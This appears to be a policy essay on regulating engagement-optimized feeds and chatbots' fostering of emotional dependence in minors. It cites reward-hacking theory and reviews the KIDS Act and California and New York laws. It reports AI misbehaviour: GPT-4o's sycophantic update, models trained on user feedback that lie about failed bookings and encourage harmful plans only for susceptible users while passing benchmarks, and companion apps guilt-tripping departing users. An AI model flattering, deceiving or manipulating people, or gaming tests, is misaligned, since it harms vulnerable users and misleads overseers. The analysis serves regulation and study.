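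The need for revision is another reason to prefer a regulator to a legislature, provided the regulator can amend its own rules, as Britain's Gambling Commission can.

### When a proxy is safe to optimize

A drafter might hope to find a permitted metric that is simpler than users' real interests but can never work against them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show how rarely one exists. They compare *policies*, which are complete rules for what a system does in each situation. A feed's ranking procedure is a policy. Let J₁ be the true value of a policy and J₂ its value according to the proxy. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π' with

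J₁(π) < J₁(π') and J₂(π) > J₂(π')

so that moving from π' to π looks like an improvement and is really a loss.

Their main theorem covers any set of policies that contains an *open set*, which roughly means policies that an engineer can adjust slightly in every direction. One example is the set of all policies that choose at random, with any probabilities. On such a set, no useful simplification of the true objective is safe from exploitation, because a proxy that nobody can exploit must rank every policy the same way the objective does, unless the proxy or the objective treats all policies as equal.

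The reason is that a feed can mix items. The values in this table are invented.

| Feed | True value to the user | Survey score |
|---|---|---|
| All pranks | 1 | 1 |
| All sketches | 2 | 3 |
| All lessons | 4 | 4 |
| Half pranks, half lessons | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The survey ranks pranks, sketches and lessons correctly. But a company that replaces the half-and-half feed with sketches raises its survey score from 2.5 to 3 and lowers the value to the user from 2.5 to 2.

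Skalse and colleagues prove that if the company can choose from only a finite list of policies, there is always a safe proxy that differs from the true objective and does not rank all policies equally. This proxy may not be simpler than the true objective, because it may separate policies that the true objective ranks equally. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this theorem. The original required only two policies that lead to different behaviour. But if there are just two policies, a proxy that ranks them correctly matches the true objective, one that reverses them is hackable, and the only other option is to rank them equally. The corrected version requires that the policies' *visit counts*, which record how often each policy leads to each situation and action, do not all lie on one line.

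A regulator could create a finite list by approving a few feeds and letting companies choose among them. In the table, the survey would be safe if the law allowed only the three unmixed feeds. But the theorem guarantees only that a safe proxy exists. To recognize it, the regulator would have to know how users' real interests rank the approved feeds, and in that case it could pick the best feed itself.

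Both results are weaker than they may sound. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", because a single misranked pair makes a proxy hackable even if no company would find that pair. In the table, a company that could fill the feed with lessons would do so and serve its users perfectly. Skalse and colleagues also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing a flawed proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings, so hacking is common but not inevitable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes only where optimization ends. In their example, a company that stopped midway would have reached the best state available.

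Limiting optimization or the available policies can therefore make a proxy safe. But Skalse and colleagues show that considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy doesn't help, because an engineer can still adjust those policies in every direction. A drafter also can't assume that companies running more than 10,000 experiments a year will optimize only weakly.

### Asking users what they value

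Surveys are the obvious replacement for engagement, and many companies already use them. Five of the seven platforms represented at the workshop behind *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* asked users about individual items, such as whether a post was worth their time. A random sample represents users better than likes and comments, which come disproportionately from a small group of very active people.

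Few people answer satisfaction surveys, so a model has to predict everyone else's answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predictions and real answers. If both follow bell curves, choosing the top tenth of items by predicted satisfaction raises actual satisfaction by about 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 1.75 for perfect predictions. This gain is useful, but ranking still relies mostly on other signals, and engagement is the most plentiful of them.

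Several participants said it was hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, so a legal minimum of 4 might exclude very little. Platforms have tried different wordings to find questions whose answers agree with the quality measures they already use. A company could use the same method to find the question that gives its most gripping videos the highest scores.

Multiple platforms reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, while other surveys did not. A company that can choose its own survey will prefer one that keeps people coming back, and the law would then have replaced return visits with a prediction of return visits as the target. Creators would adapt too. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, written by the organizers of the browser-extension experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X, suggests that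 journalists and politicians might change their content to succeed under a new ranking. The organizers see this as a benefit, which would be true if the ranking rewarded the right thing.

Honest answers can also favour tempting items. In the model by Anwar and colleagues, temptation affects ratings too, though less than it affects choices. In the earlier example, the cat video had an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 9, and the lecture had 6 and 1. If enrichment makes up 60% of a rating, the scores are

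cat video: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.8

lecture: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4.0

The cat video wins unless enrichment makes up more than two thirds of the rating.

An average can hide the people the law is meant to protect. If 97% of users rate a feed 4.2 and the other 3% rate it 1, the average is 4.1 and the feed passes. Some compulsive users would not give a low rating at all, since people with problematic Facebook use rated their time there as more valuable than other users did.

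Broader questions about people's lives are harder to game, but ranking changes barely affect the answers. According to the workshop paper, these changes usually move measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Detecting an effect of that size takes about 6,300 people in each group. One platform advised that "a narrow scope works", since reducing teenagers' unwanted contact from strangers is possible but raising their general well-being is difficult. This suggests asking about lost sleep rather than happiness.

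Milli and colleagues tested what would happen if a platform ranked posts by what users say they want. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. They slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked the political tweets in that feed 0.18 standard deviations less than those in the chronological feed. Engagement was therefore a worse guide to what users wanted in politics than in other subjects.

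Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each user had rated highest. It contained less anger and less partisan content than the engagement feed, mostly because it dropped tweets from the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The new target also did not account for exposure to people who disagree. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without narrowing the range of views.

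That small repair is an example of the revision Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. The experiment had only about 20 tweets per user. It measured neither time spent nor compulsive use, so it cannot show whether a feed based on stated preferences would let people stop more easily.

### Long-term value as the required target

A law could instead require companies to optimize for something good. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by an expert group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, proposes "long-term value to users", meaning what users want when they think ahead, which is close to considered preference. Minors would get a feed optimized for it by default, and a platform without enough information about what minors value would have to give them an unpersonalized feed.

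The proposal deliberately lets each platform choose how to measure long-term value. Platforms may use settings that users choose, surveys, or predictions based on either, but may not infer value from ambiguous behaviour alone. Yet in discussing which metrics a company should disclose, Moehring and colleagues list daily active use as one way a platform might measure long-term value. A company could cite that passage, report the 60% return rate as evidence of value, and put item A back on top. A statute based on the report should state that return visits can count as evidence of value but are not enough to establish it.

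Moehring and colleagues propose that platforms publish how heavily their rankings weigh each signal. They also anticipate that a company could make viewing time look unimportant by changing the unit. For example, X's weight of 0.004 per predicted second is the same as 0.24 per minute. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its signal removes the effect of the unit. If predicted viewing times have a standard deviation of 30 seconds, or half a minute, the result is 0.12 in either unit.

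They would also require *holdout experiments*, in which a random group of users keeps the existing design for at least 12 months while everyone else receives the year's changes. The company would publish how the groups differ in retention, survey answers and measures of harm. Because the company could cheat by neglecting the old design to make the new one look better, an independent auditor would inspect both.

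This is the most practical part of the report, because it measures the combined effect of many launches and doesn't depend on anyone's account of the company's intent. But it compares this year's feed with last year's, so a service that already kept children awake would look harmless if it got no worse.

### Objectives that leave the user's habits alone

Some researchers want to change the software's target so that it can't score better by changing its users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) notes that a recommender trained for long-term engagement can increase it by making people's tastes easier to satisfy. The paper proposes an objective that adds up three scores for each item a user chooses: its value under the user's current preferences, under the preferences the user started with, and under the preferences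 the user would have developed with random recommendations. A feed that changes its users a great deal scores badly on the last two.

They tested this on simulated users.

| Average total value according to | Ordinary objective | Objective with all three scores |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

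The new objective greatly reduced the unwanted shifts. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it was 30%, which few companies would accept unless a law required it. They also designed the simulation so that an ordinary recommender could gain from manipulation, and the gain may be smaller in real feeds.

The method's main weakness for compulsive use is that it protects only people's preferences. A feed can leave someone's taste for cooking videos unchanged and still keep that person up until three in the morning. Another weakness is that a teenager whose use is already compulsive has starting preferences that nobody should want to preserve.

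In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) take a different approach that avoids having to say which preferences are good. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to manipulate it for the worse. The system still tries to earn its reward, but it gets no credit for reward it earns by changing the delicate part. To calculate this, an engineer works out what the reward would have been had the delicate part developed as it would under a default action.

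Suppose the delicate part is the strength of a user's habit, and a stronger habit leads to more viewing the next day. The numbers are invented.

| Item | Minutes today | Extra minutes tomorrow through habit | Ordinary objective | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliffhanger | 5 | 6 | 11 | 5 |
| Complete story | 7 | 1 | 8 | 7 |

The ordinary system shows the cliffhanger, while the path-specific system shows the complete story. But if the cliffhanger held people for 8 minutes today, the path-specific system would show it too, and the habit would grow as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They suggest political beliefs might be fairly stable. Habits probably aren't, since people can form them around products that nobody designed to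 be habit-forming.

The method is therefore an engineering version of a ban on aiming for compulsive use, and it has the same gap, because it removes the incentive to create such use but doesn't prevent it. It would also be hard to enforce. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments cannot identify these path-specific effects beyond a single step, so an inspector would have to trust the company's model of how habits form.

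### Comparing a ban, a cap and a duty

The table compares the outcomes of the main legal options for the recommender with four attributes, assuming the company obeys each rule and then optimizes as far as it can. A ban on a metric removes it from the proxy, while a duty to optimize something else adds to the proxy. A cap on harm leaves the proxy unchanged but limits how far an omitted attribute can fall.

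| Rule | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Revenue may not be a target | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Well-being may not fall below 5 | 6.12 | 6.12 | 0 | 5 | 17.2 |
| Well-being must be a target, with equal weight | 5.77 | 5.77 | 0 | 5.77 | 17.3 |

The ban does worst because the company puts all its effort into its one remaining target. The exact numbers depend on the equal weights and on the unrealistic assumption that someone can measure well-being accurately. A ban would do better if the forbidden metric itself caused the harm. None of the rules preserves diversity, which they all leave out.

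Each option requires the regulator to define something different.

| Rule | What the regulator must define | How the old target can return |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a metric | The metric, and whether the ban covers ranking, training and launch decisions | A permitted metric that moves with the forbidden one |
| Cap on measured harm | The harm, how to measure it, whose harm counts, and the limit | The wording or timing of a survey, or a change in who counts as a user |
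| Duty to optimize something else | What is good for users, and what counts as evidence of it | A measure of value that rewards return visits |

The ban requires the least knowledge of psychology and gives the least protection. The duty requires the most knowledge, because someone has to define a good life online for millions of teenagers who want different things. In the United States, the duty may also look like the government telling a publisher what to promote. A cap falls between the two, because people who disagree about what a feed is for can still agree that it shouldn't keep children awake on school nights.

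Caps have their own loopholes. If 300 of a service's 10,000 young users are compulsive, the rate is 3%. The company can bring it down to 2% by signing up 5,000 more who rarely open the app, without helping any of the 300. The regulator can prevent this by counting only minors who use the service on, say, at least ten days a month. It can also run the survey itself. Moehring and colleagues point out that regulators in Britain and Australia already survey people about their online experiences without needing platform data.

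A company could easily evade a cap on the harm from each launch, even by accident. It might make 100 changes in a year, each raising the share of compulsive young users by 0.01 percentage points. Detecting one of these increases from a base of 3% would take about 46 million users in each group, which is more than most services have. Together the changes raise the share from 3% to 4%, which an experiment with about 5,300 users in each group could detect if it identified every case correctly. The cap should therefore apply to the year's changes combined, measured against a holdout group. To address harm already in the feed when the year began, the regulator would still need a limit on total harm and a questionnaire accurate enough to enforce it.

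## Applying the definitions to chatbots and emotional dependence

A chatbot has no ranked list of posts to reorder, so most rules written for feeds do not fit it. It also writes its own replies, so the company can less easily blame other people's posts. The harm differs somewhat too. *Emotional dependence* is reliance on a chatbot for emotional support that the user struggles to reduce, or that displaces human relationships. A teenager who confides in a chatbot for ten minutes every night and no longer talks to friends may be dependent, even though the usage log looks normal.

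### Training on users' approval

A company can unintentionally train a chatbot to flatter people. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were then using. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

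The cause was probably a change in how the model was rewarded during training. In reinforcement learning, the reward for each reply combines several signals, such as correctness, safety and user approval. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting flattery.

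The arithmetic resembles that of a feed. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are

frank reply: 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering reply: 0.6 + 0.3w

Flattery wins once w exceeds one third. Nobody has to ask for it, and OpenAI's own written principles for its models discouraged it.

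Before the launch, automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. Since user approval was both a training signal and a launch criterion, the launch tests were poorly suited to catching a model that had become too good at winning approval.

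In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with advice that people later regret, but it may not help with dependence, because someone can be satisfied for months with a chatbot that has replaced their friends. The GPT‑4o update was available too briefly to show whether it made anyone dependent.

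### How training can single out a few users

Average approval can also hide what happens to a minority of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the model talked to these users, and the researchers trained it towards replies that earned especially positive feedback and away from those that earned especially negative feedback.

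The experiments covered four kinds of conversation. When a flight booking failed out of the user's sight, the model learned to pretend that the booking had succeeded. It learned to agree with extreme political opinions. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence if the user wanted to hear that. The models already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all of these situations, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

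Few real people would reward a therapist for such advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model learned to recognize those users from background information about them and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This table uses invented approval rates to show why training favours this behaviour.

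| The model's replies | Approval from the susceptible 2% | Approval from the other 98% | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank with everyone | 30% | 80% | 79.0% |
| Flattering with everyone | 90% | 20% | 21.4% |
| Flattering only with the susceptible | 90% | 80% | 80.2% |

Flattering only the susceptible users raises overall approval by 1.2 percentage points. A team reviewing a launch would see a slight improvement.

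Standard benchmarks also did not detect the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores on public tests of flattery and toxic language did not differ from the original's. Adding ordinary safety data, even as three quarters of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, however, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of booking at all.

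The simulated users are the experiment's main weakness. Williams and colleagues described the susceptible users as gullible or overdependent, although the targeting still occurred without that cue. The conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges, so the experiment shows manipulation but not dependence that builds up over weeks.

Ratings from real users show a similar but less dramatic pattern. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion.

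### How researchers measure dependence

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies in March 2025. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned people to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They used separate questionnaires for emotional dependence and problematic use, and also measured loneliness and contact with other people.

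People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more. Every group also had a chatbot, so the trial cannot show how much dependence chatbots add compared with having none. The comparisons between assigned groups are better evidence on causes. Surprisingly, personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent, so a rule that kept chatbots off emotional subjects might restrict the wrong conversations.

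The second study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang and colleagues, 2025), used automated classifiers to search more than three million conversations for emotional cues, and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of people produced a disproportionate share of the cues, and very heavy users were more likely to report signs of dependence. A classifier that detects when someone calls ChatGPT a friend can't detect whether that person has stopped seeing other friends, which is the part of the definition a regulator would care about most.

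*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, examines the product rather than the user. The researchers had software hold conversations with popular companion apps and then say goodbye. Across five apps, an average of 37% of replies to the goodbye included an attempt to keep the user in the conversation, for example by inducing guilt or hinting at something the user would miss. A sixth app, made for mental wellness, never did this. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, mainly because they made people curious or angry, not because people were enjoying themselves more.

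This is strong evidence of unwanted use, since the users had just said they were leaving. It is weaker evidence of dependence, because the participants were responding to a single goodbye and some of the tactics also made people more inclined to abandon the app. The AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026) found 276 manipulative design patterns and 171 instances of human-like presentation in five popular apps. Those totals show that such features are common, but they don't measure how the features affect users.

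*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) comes closest to the experiment a regulator needs. Kirk and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. They then randomly assigned people to the different versions, in trials with 3,532 participants overall. Moderately relationship-seeking versions produced the most attachment, so a company ordered to tone down an extremely relationship-seeking companion could make it harder for users to give up.

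Surveys give much higher numbers. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a YouGov poll of 970 French people aged 11 to 17. Among those who used generative AI, 92% said they spent more time than they would like on at least one of the tools covered. Asking about several tools inflates this figure. If someone uses three tools and has an independent 50% chance of saying this about each, the chance of saying it at least once is 87.5%. Comparing tools is more useful, and 59% of users of AI companions said it about them, compared with 45% of users of general-purpose chatbots. Galissaire warns that the answers are not evidence of addiction. They measure something closer to considered preference, and this measure too includes nearly all users.

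Questionnaires on "AI addiction" have mostly inherited the faults of the social media scales. Researchers again ask about symptoms such as preoccupation, tolerance and withdrawal, with the name of the product changed. A programmer who thinks about a chatbot all day, uses it more every month and is irritable during an outage may score highly despite only using it for work. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) similarly argue in *People are not becoming "AIholic"* that studies of "ChatGPT addiction" have not established the functional impairment that a disorder requires. Billieux had made the same complaint about addiction research on everyday behaviour a decade earlier.

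Satchell and colleagues' satirical scale of addiction to friends illustrates a practical problem with measuring dependence on companion apps. These apps imitate friends, and missing someone or wanting to tell them about your day is a sign of ordinary friendship. A questionnaire on emotional dependence therefore needs to ask whether the person has tried to cut down and failed, and what has happened to their sleep and their other relationships. It should also allow for people who had no close relationships for a chatbot to displace.

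### Article 14 of the KIDS Act

Negreiro and Anaç (2026) noted in a May briefing for the European Parliament that the EU had no legal framework specific to AI companions. The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation might cover some of them, but its drafters did not have people's relationships with AI companions in mind. Article 14 of the Commission's proposed KIDS Act would address AI companions directly.

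*Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) sets out the main duties. Chatbots that minors can use must not simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, they may not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Providers must assess the risks before release and, unless they are small companies, keep monitoring them afterwards. Social networks and games that contain a chatbot may not switch it on automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it.

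The article avoids a common drafting mistake by covering general chatbots as well as companions. The British government plans to bar under-18s from "romantic companion" chatbots, but McStay (2026) points out in *Intimate Functionality* that ChatGPT is overwhelmingly the tool teenagers use, and that they treat it as a confidant. A rule limited to products sold as companions would miss most of those conversations.

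Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* ("The EU KIDS Act targets AI chatbots that are too friendly"). But the act's text bans a simulated relationship only if it is likely to cause dependence, so a provider may offer a lonely teenager a friendly chatbot but has to predict when the teenager will come to depend on it. Roeingh describes a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them, and promises always to be there. Months of such messages might break a rule even if no single message does.

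"Likely" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a design will probably make a given child dependent, or that it will probably make at least one child dependent. A design that makes one minor in 10,000 dependent would not breach the rule under the first reading, but would under the second if the service were large. The words "a child" in California's Design Code raised the same difficulty. The KIDS Act's rule for feeds covers designs "intended or likely" to encourage compulsive use, but the quoted part of Article 14 mentions only likelihood. Under that wording, evidence that a company wanted dependent users would help to prove a breach but would not be enough by itself.

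The limit on memory is much more precise, and it resembles a rule about feed data. An inspector could mention a dog's name to a chatbot, start a new conversation the next day, and check whether the chatbot recalls it. The limit also addresses a real mechanism. The model that Williams and colleagues trained recognized susceptible users from background information, and OpenAI has seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

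The rule would also affect harmless products. Every evening, a maths tutoring chatbot would lose its record of which fractions the pupil finds hard. A companion chatbot could also avoid much of the rule by never ending a conversation, because a six-month thread is itself a record of what the user has said. The law would need to define when a conversation ends, perhaps after a set number of hours. The safety exception requires the provider to keep information it may not otherwise use. A chatbot's replies should take into account that a child talked about suicide the night before, but an inspector can't tell from those replies whether the stored record has also made the chatbot warmer.

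Roeingh notes that Article 14 does not expressly address training, although training can produce the behaviour the article is meant to prevent. The omission matters more for evidence than for liability, because a ban on an effect applies whatever caused it. People will dispute for years whether a companion is likely to create dependence, but whether its training score included minors' thumbs-ups is a question of fact. A drafter could add a sentence such as "No provider shall use minors' approval, conversation length or return visits as a reward in training a chatbot."

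This would not remove the incentive entirely. A company could train on adults' approval and offer the resulting model to children, or it could rely on paid raters, who also like flattery. Williams and colleagues expect paid raters to be somewhat safer, because the model usually has no information about the rater and so cannot exploit their particular weaknesses.

The proposal relies heavily on auditors and parents to find problems. LaCasse reports in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* that large platforms would have to submit compliance plans and have an independent auditor examine new products, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide revenue. Parents would control access for children under 13. Yet in the French survey, 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, while parents put the figure at 26%, so many parents would be supervising use they don't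 know about.

### California, New York and the clause that disappeared

American legislators have moved faster but have mostly regulated other things. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is among the best known. It requires companies to look for signs of suicidal thoughts and offer a referral to crisis counselling, block sexually explicit content for minors, remind minors that the chatbot is not human, and prompt them to take breaks (Rogers, BillTrack50, 2026).

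The break reminder appears every three hours of continuing use. A teenager who has twelve separate 20-minute conversations in a day spends four hours with the chatbot and may never see one. The reminder that the chatbot is artificial probably does little to reduce dependence either, since most people who grow attached to a companion app already know it is artificial.

An earlier version of SB 243 came closer to addressing the problem. It would have required companies to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as a slot machine does, or from encouraging more engagement. Legislators removed the clause before the bill passed. The clause would have been hard to apply as written, because a chatbot has no payout. If a warm reply counts as a reward, every chatbot gives rewards unpredictably, since language models choose their words partly at random.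 The clause would have worked better for separate features that a drafter could ban by name, such as a "selfie" from the companion that arrives after a random number of messages.

New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires crisis referrals and a reminder at least every three hours that the user is not talking to a human. It applies to users of all ages. The law defines a companion as a system that remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. An engineer can check for each feature, but because all three are necessary, a company could avoid the law by removing only the unprompted questions. California's definition instead depends on whether a system is capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship. This standard is harder to avoid but also harder to interpret.

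Suppose a 15-year-old tells a companion app that it is bedtime, and the app replies that it will be lonely. The table shows how each text would treat that reply. The last row is from the *Model State Law* that the consumer group Public Citizen offers to legislators.

| Text | What it restricts | Does it forbid the reply? |
|---|---|---|
| KIDS Act, Article 14 (proposed) | Simulated relationships likely to create emotional dependence | Only if dependence is a likely result |
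| SB 243 | Sexual content for minors; missing reminders and crisis referrals | No |
| SB 243, dropped clause | Unpredictable rewards; encouragement of more engagement | Probably |
| New York | Missing reminders and crisis referrals | No |
| Public Citizen's model law | Simulated feelings, simulated relationships, and nudges to return for companionship | Yes |

Public Citizen's wording is the easiest to apply because it describes what appears on the screen. A chatbot that claims to have feelings breaks the rule whether or not anyone becomes dependent. But the definition is broad. Read literally, it includes "I'm glad that helped", and probably a character in an interactive story who is afraid of the dark.

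Industry groups object to breadth of this kind. ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) argues that bans would block legitimate uses, require troublesome age checks, and often regulate general chatbots along with companions. The first point has some force, since a shy teenager may practise a difficult conversation with a chatbot before having it with a person. The last is a weaker objection, given how many teenagers confide in general chatbots. Governor Newsom shared the first concern in October 2025, when he vetoed a stricter California bill, AB 1064, saying it might amount to a ban for minors. The bill would have kept children from using companions that could foreseeably put validating their beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety.

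A narrower rule could draw on De Freitas's results: "When a user says they are leaving, the chatbot shall not give them a reason to stay." An inspector could test this with automated accounts, without the company's help, and few users would miss the forbidden replies. The rule would need an exception for when a user's goodbye suggests suicide, because the chatbot ought to keep that person talking. It would also need a companion rule on notifications, because an app could accept a goodbye and then send a message ten minutes later saying it misses the user. The rule would remove a feature that keeps people talking after they have decided to stop, but it would not prevent dependence on a chatbot that is simply kind and always available.

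### What laboratories test and publish

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on emotional reliance. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), the company distinguished healthy engagement from concerning patterns, such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. This pattern is close to the definition of emotional dependence. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened attachment.

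ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is 1.2 million people. Such cases are difficult to detect accurately because they are so rare. If the detector wrongly flagged just one unaffected user in 1,000, about 800,000 of those 1.2 million people would be false positives. OpenAI called its figures initial estimates. They also differ fivefold depending on whether one counts users or messages, so a company could exploit a law that capped "the rate of emotional reliance" without specifying which to count.

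Anthropic counts conversations instead. In the 2026 analysis by Sharma and colleagues, severe attachment to Claude appeared in roughly one conversation in 1,200, and severe reliance or dependency in one in 2,500. These figures cannot be compared with OpenAI's to determine which product is safer, because the two companies use different definitions, units and thresholds for severity. Both companies also lack a way to see whether a user has friends.

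OpenAI also tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations involving emotional reliance. An automated grader judged that 97% of its replies complied with OpenAI's guidelines, up from 50% for the previous version. The company said it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests before future releases, which closes the gap it had admitted after the GPT-4o episode. But the clinicians who reviewed replies on mental health and reliance agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The 97% score therefore shows consistency with one grader's reading of the guidelines, and a second panel of experts might well give a different number. The score also does not measure how people fared after the conversation.

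### Whether a benchmark could show compliance

A regulator might still want to write such a test into law, because it would give companies clear notice and its results would be easy to compare. The risk is that companies would train their chatbots on the test.

In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas. Training a model directly on similar dilemmas raised its score, but separate audits of its behaviour showed no improvement. Training it to advise *people* facing ethical dilemmas, which is much less like the test, cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents explaining the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped.

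So two companies could report the same excellent score even though only one of their models had improved outside the test. The dilemmas were not about emotional reliance, but nothing suggests that handling reliance would be easier to teach from examples. Williams and colleagues similarly found that safety training improved their models' benchmark scores but left the manipulation in place, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

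Independent testing helps only if the company cannot predict the test cases. The Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would require independent safety testing before a company releases a chatbot that minors are likely to use. The tester would have to keep the cases secret, replace them regularly, write them in varied styles and look for targeting. If a chatbot manipulates only the 2% of users who are susceptible, a test with 100 randomly chosen user profiles has a 13% chance of including none of them (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13). Even a test that catches every instance would show about 98% compliance, enough to clear a legal pass mark of 97%. The results for vulnerable users therefore need a separate pass mark.

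A test before release cannot detect harm that takes months to appear. To find it, a regulator would need a holdout experiment like the one proposed for feeds, in which users of the old and new models are later asked whether they have tried and failed to cut down and how much time they spend with other people. If 0.15% of users are dependent initially, detecting a rise to 0.20% would take about 110,000 people in each group, assuming that the questionnaire identifies every case correctly. ChatGPT has enough users for such an experiment. Small companion apps do not, even though their users may be at greater risk, so a regulator would have to rely on rules about these apps' visible features, such as how they respond when a user says goodbye.
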